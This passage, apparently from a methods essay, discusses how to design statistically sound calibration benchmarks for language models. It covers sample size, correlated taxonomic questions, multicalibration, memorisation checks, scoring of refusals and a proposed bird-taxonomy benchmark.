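If DanRKAlex used these conventional error rates, the estimate of 1,000 questions for Sonnet 4.6 against Opus implies a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, and the estimate of over 3,000 for Sonnet 5 against Opus implies at most 0.05. If the differences between two models' scores on each question follow a bell curve, a model with a lead of 0.05 would beat its rival on about 52% of questions. With 54 questions, the margin of error on that lead is 0.27 standard deviations, so either model could be the better one. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true difference, so a difference half as large would take four times as many questions.

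Repeating each question also helps, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 6.6, because the remaining variation comes from the choice of questions.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repetition. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, which repetition can't reduce.

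Comparing more models creates more chances of finding a false difference. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. The software library in *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 15 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, to count as significant. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a difference at that threshold takes about 1.8 times as many questions as an uncorrected 5% test.

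### Questions that share errors

The formula counts independent questions, and related taxa are not independent. A model that overestimates the hawks in *Accipiter* will probably overestimate their family too. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 54 bird questions formed 18 groups of a genus, its family and its order, with a correlation of 0.5. They would be worth 27 independent questions, and the margin of error for 80% coverage would rise from 11 points to 15.

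The effect can be much larger. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

Many evaluations do not account for this and other sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a 95% confidence interval will contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

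Resampling by group solves the problem without a formula. To get an interval for coverage, an experimenter draws families at random with replacement, keeps every question about each chosen family and its genera, and recalculates the coverage. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Shah and colleagues resampled tracts together with their block groups in this way. Repeated answers to a question and paraphrases of it also belong in the same group, because they are not new questions.

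### Calibration at each level

Pooling the levels of a hierarchy can hide serious miscalibration. Suppose a model identifies birds from descriptions and always states 70% confidence. It gets 90% of the orders right but only 50% of the genera.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 70% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
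| Genera | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Equal mix | 70% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The pooled ECE is zero although the model is off by 20 points on every question. The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of questions. If four fifths of them concerned genera, accuracy would be 58% and the ECE would be 0.12, with no change in the model. A coherence check would also miss the problem, because giving 70% to both the genus and the order satisfies the rule that the genus can't be more probable than the order.

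Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, state the condition as follows. For a group $g$ that contains a share $\mu(g)$ of the answers,

$$\sum_v \Pr(p=v\mid g)\,\bigl(v-\mathrm{acc}_{v,g}\bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)}$$

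The left side is the average squared gap between each stated probability $v$ and the accuracy of the group's answers that were given that probability. The experimenter chooses the tolerance $\alpha$, and smaller groups are allowed a larger error. In the example, the left side is 0.2² = 0.04 for genera, which make up half of the answers, so the model passes only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

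A procedure can correct a model's probabilities until they meet the condition. It finds the combination of group and stated probability where a correction would most reduce the Brier score, replaces that probability with the accuracy observed for that combination, and repeats. In the example, it would change 70% to 50% for genera and to 90% for orders.

Fedorova and colleagues credit Detommaso and colleagues with applying multicalibration to language models, using the topics of questions as groups. Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the model's written reasoning. After correction by topic, computer security answers with 70 to 80% confidence had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise. Across four question sets, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by a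 further 4.5 to 15.0%.

The natural way to group questions in a taxonomic benchmark is by level, by taxon size, and by whether the taxon is settled or disputed, but each division leaves fewer answers per group. If the 54 bird questions were split evenly between three levels, the margin of error for 80% coverage would be 18 points at each level. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee coherence, so a benchmark has to test both.

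### Memorised answers, refusals and formats

Models may have memorised published species counts, and even perfect calibration on remembered answers is weak evidence of calibration when they have to estimate. Leaked outcomes make forecasting tests uninformative for the same reason. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and keep them private, which avoids the problem but prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

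Shah and colleagues used public data to test whether gpt-6.1-sol had memorised census figures. They asked it for survey estimates of each area's population, which differ slightly from the 2020 census figures. If it had memorised the census figures, its answers should have been unusually close to them. Its answers were closer to the census than to the survey in 60% of areas, exactly the share the researchers expected from an equally accurate estimator with no memory of either figure. A bird benchmark could run the same test with two editions of a checklist.

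A benchmark that drops refused questions can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.05 on 60 easy questions and 0.30 on 40 hard ones, for an average of 0.15. If it refuses all the hard ones and the benchmark drops them, its score improves to 0.05. ConfidenceBench instead scores a refusal as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence, which has an expected score of 0.1875. The model's average would then be 0.105. Refusing still improves its score, but only because admitting ignorance scores better than the overconfident answers it would have given to the hard questions.

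That treatment assumes that refusals reflect ignorance. Most refusals in ConfidenceBench concerned the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those were about copyright. These refusals, like Claude Fable 5's refusal to count birds, provide no evidence about calibration. A benchmark should therefore also report refusals and their reasons separately.

The number of answer options affects the scores too. Kissling and colleagues found that calibration improved as they offered more options. The Brier score also falls as options are added, even if the model is only guessing. A model that guesses among $k$ options and states a confidence of $1/k$ has an expected score of $\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$, which is 0.1875 for four options but 0.016 for 60. If a benchmark offers more genera than orders, a lower score on genera may reflect only the longer list.

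A 0 to 100 scale encourages rounding, but the way a question asks for uncertainty also affects the answers in other ways. Models may misunderstand p10, p50 and p90, so *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* suggests asking for one percentile at a time, or for a standard deviation. Benchmark designers could try each format on a small sample before choosing one.

Agreement among repeated answers measures confidence without depending on such wording. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on open models' long answers to science questions. Only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated, while the confidence that instruction-tuned models stated did not correlate with accuracy. A benchmark that already repeats its questions can calculate this agreement from the answers it collects.

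### Comparison with people and with choices

A model's calibration score is easier to interpret next to a human score. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in live competitions between people and models. Each question was a series of increasingly easy clues, and teams had to answer as early as possible, which allowed confidence to be measured at several stages of the same question. Across 1,749 records of when teams answered, how confident they were and whether they were correct, people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

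ConfidenceBench also has a human baseline, but from only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each scored 0.103. One person's result can't show how people in general would do.

A benchmark can also test whether a model's stated probabilities match its choices. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of the causes of a child's fever or crying. In separate sessions, the models stated the probability of the condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

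Once the stated probability is known, the model's choice should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Knowing the patient's true condition made the choice less than 1% easier to predict in some combinations, but 23% easier for DeepSeek R1 on the fever task.

Models should also become more likely to diagnose a condition as the probability they state for it rises. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort never significantly violated this rule. Llama violated it in half of the comparisons between "yes" and "no" on diabetes.

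Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and the models whose choices best matched their probabilities were not consistently the most coherent. A benchmark therefore can't measure one property and infer the other. A bird benchmark could test choices with the answer-or-pass scoring that Ghosh and colleagues used, for example by asking whether a genus has more than 40 species.

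### A design for a stronger benchmark

The following design still covers birds but uses only genera and families. Birds have only a few dozen orders, too few to bring the margin of error for coverage at that level much below 12 points. A designer who wants a third level would have to add other animals.

1. Name the reference list. Every question gives the name and version of the list, such as AviList 2025, and says whether to count extinct species. A random tenth of the questions also appear without the name, to measure how much of the models' uncertainty comes from not knowing which list applies.

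2. Ask about complete families. The designer draws families at random from groups with different numbers of genera, then asks about each chosen family and every genus in it. The sample should include families with a single genus. As with census tracts that contain one block group, the two counts must be equal, so any consistent difference comes from the label.

3. Ask for the mean as well as p10, p50 and p90, because only the means have to add up.

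4. Use a new session for every question and ask each one five times at the model's normal temperature. The differences between runs supply the noise floor for coherence error. In a second version, the family question lists the genera, which shows how much of the incoherence comes from missing information.

5. Score each level separately. The main scores are coverage and the interval score, with counts on a logarithmic scale so that large families don't dominate. For comparison, a simple baseline gives every taxon at a level the same range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of all taxa at that level. A refusal receives this range too, and the report lists refusals separately.

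6. Resample whole families for every interval, and compare models on the same questions with a correction for the number of pairs.

7. Test the analysis on known cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is a false alarm. An experimenter could also create a known effect, by halving the width of one model's ranges, and confirm that the analysis detects the change.

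8. Write down the hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before querying any model.

A benchmark with 150 families and an average of four genera in each would have 750 questions and need 3,750 calls per model for the main version. The margin of error for 80% coverage would be about six points for families and, if scores within a family have a correlation of 0.3, about four points for genera.

Under the same assumption, the 750 questions would carry about as much information as 340 independent ones and could detect a difference between models as small as 0.15 standard deviations. That is still three times the apparent difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus. Detecting a difference that small would take about 6,600 questions, which is more than the number of bird genera and families combined.

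Writing the plan first also keeps failed predictions visible. Shah and colleagues predicted that asking about a tract and its block groups in one call would make models worse at ranking the block groups by size. The data did not support this, and gpt-5.4's rankings improved.
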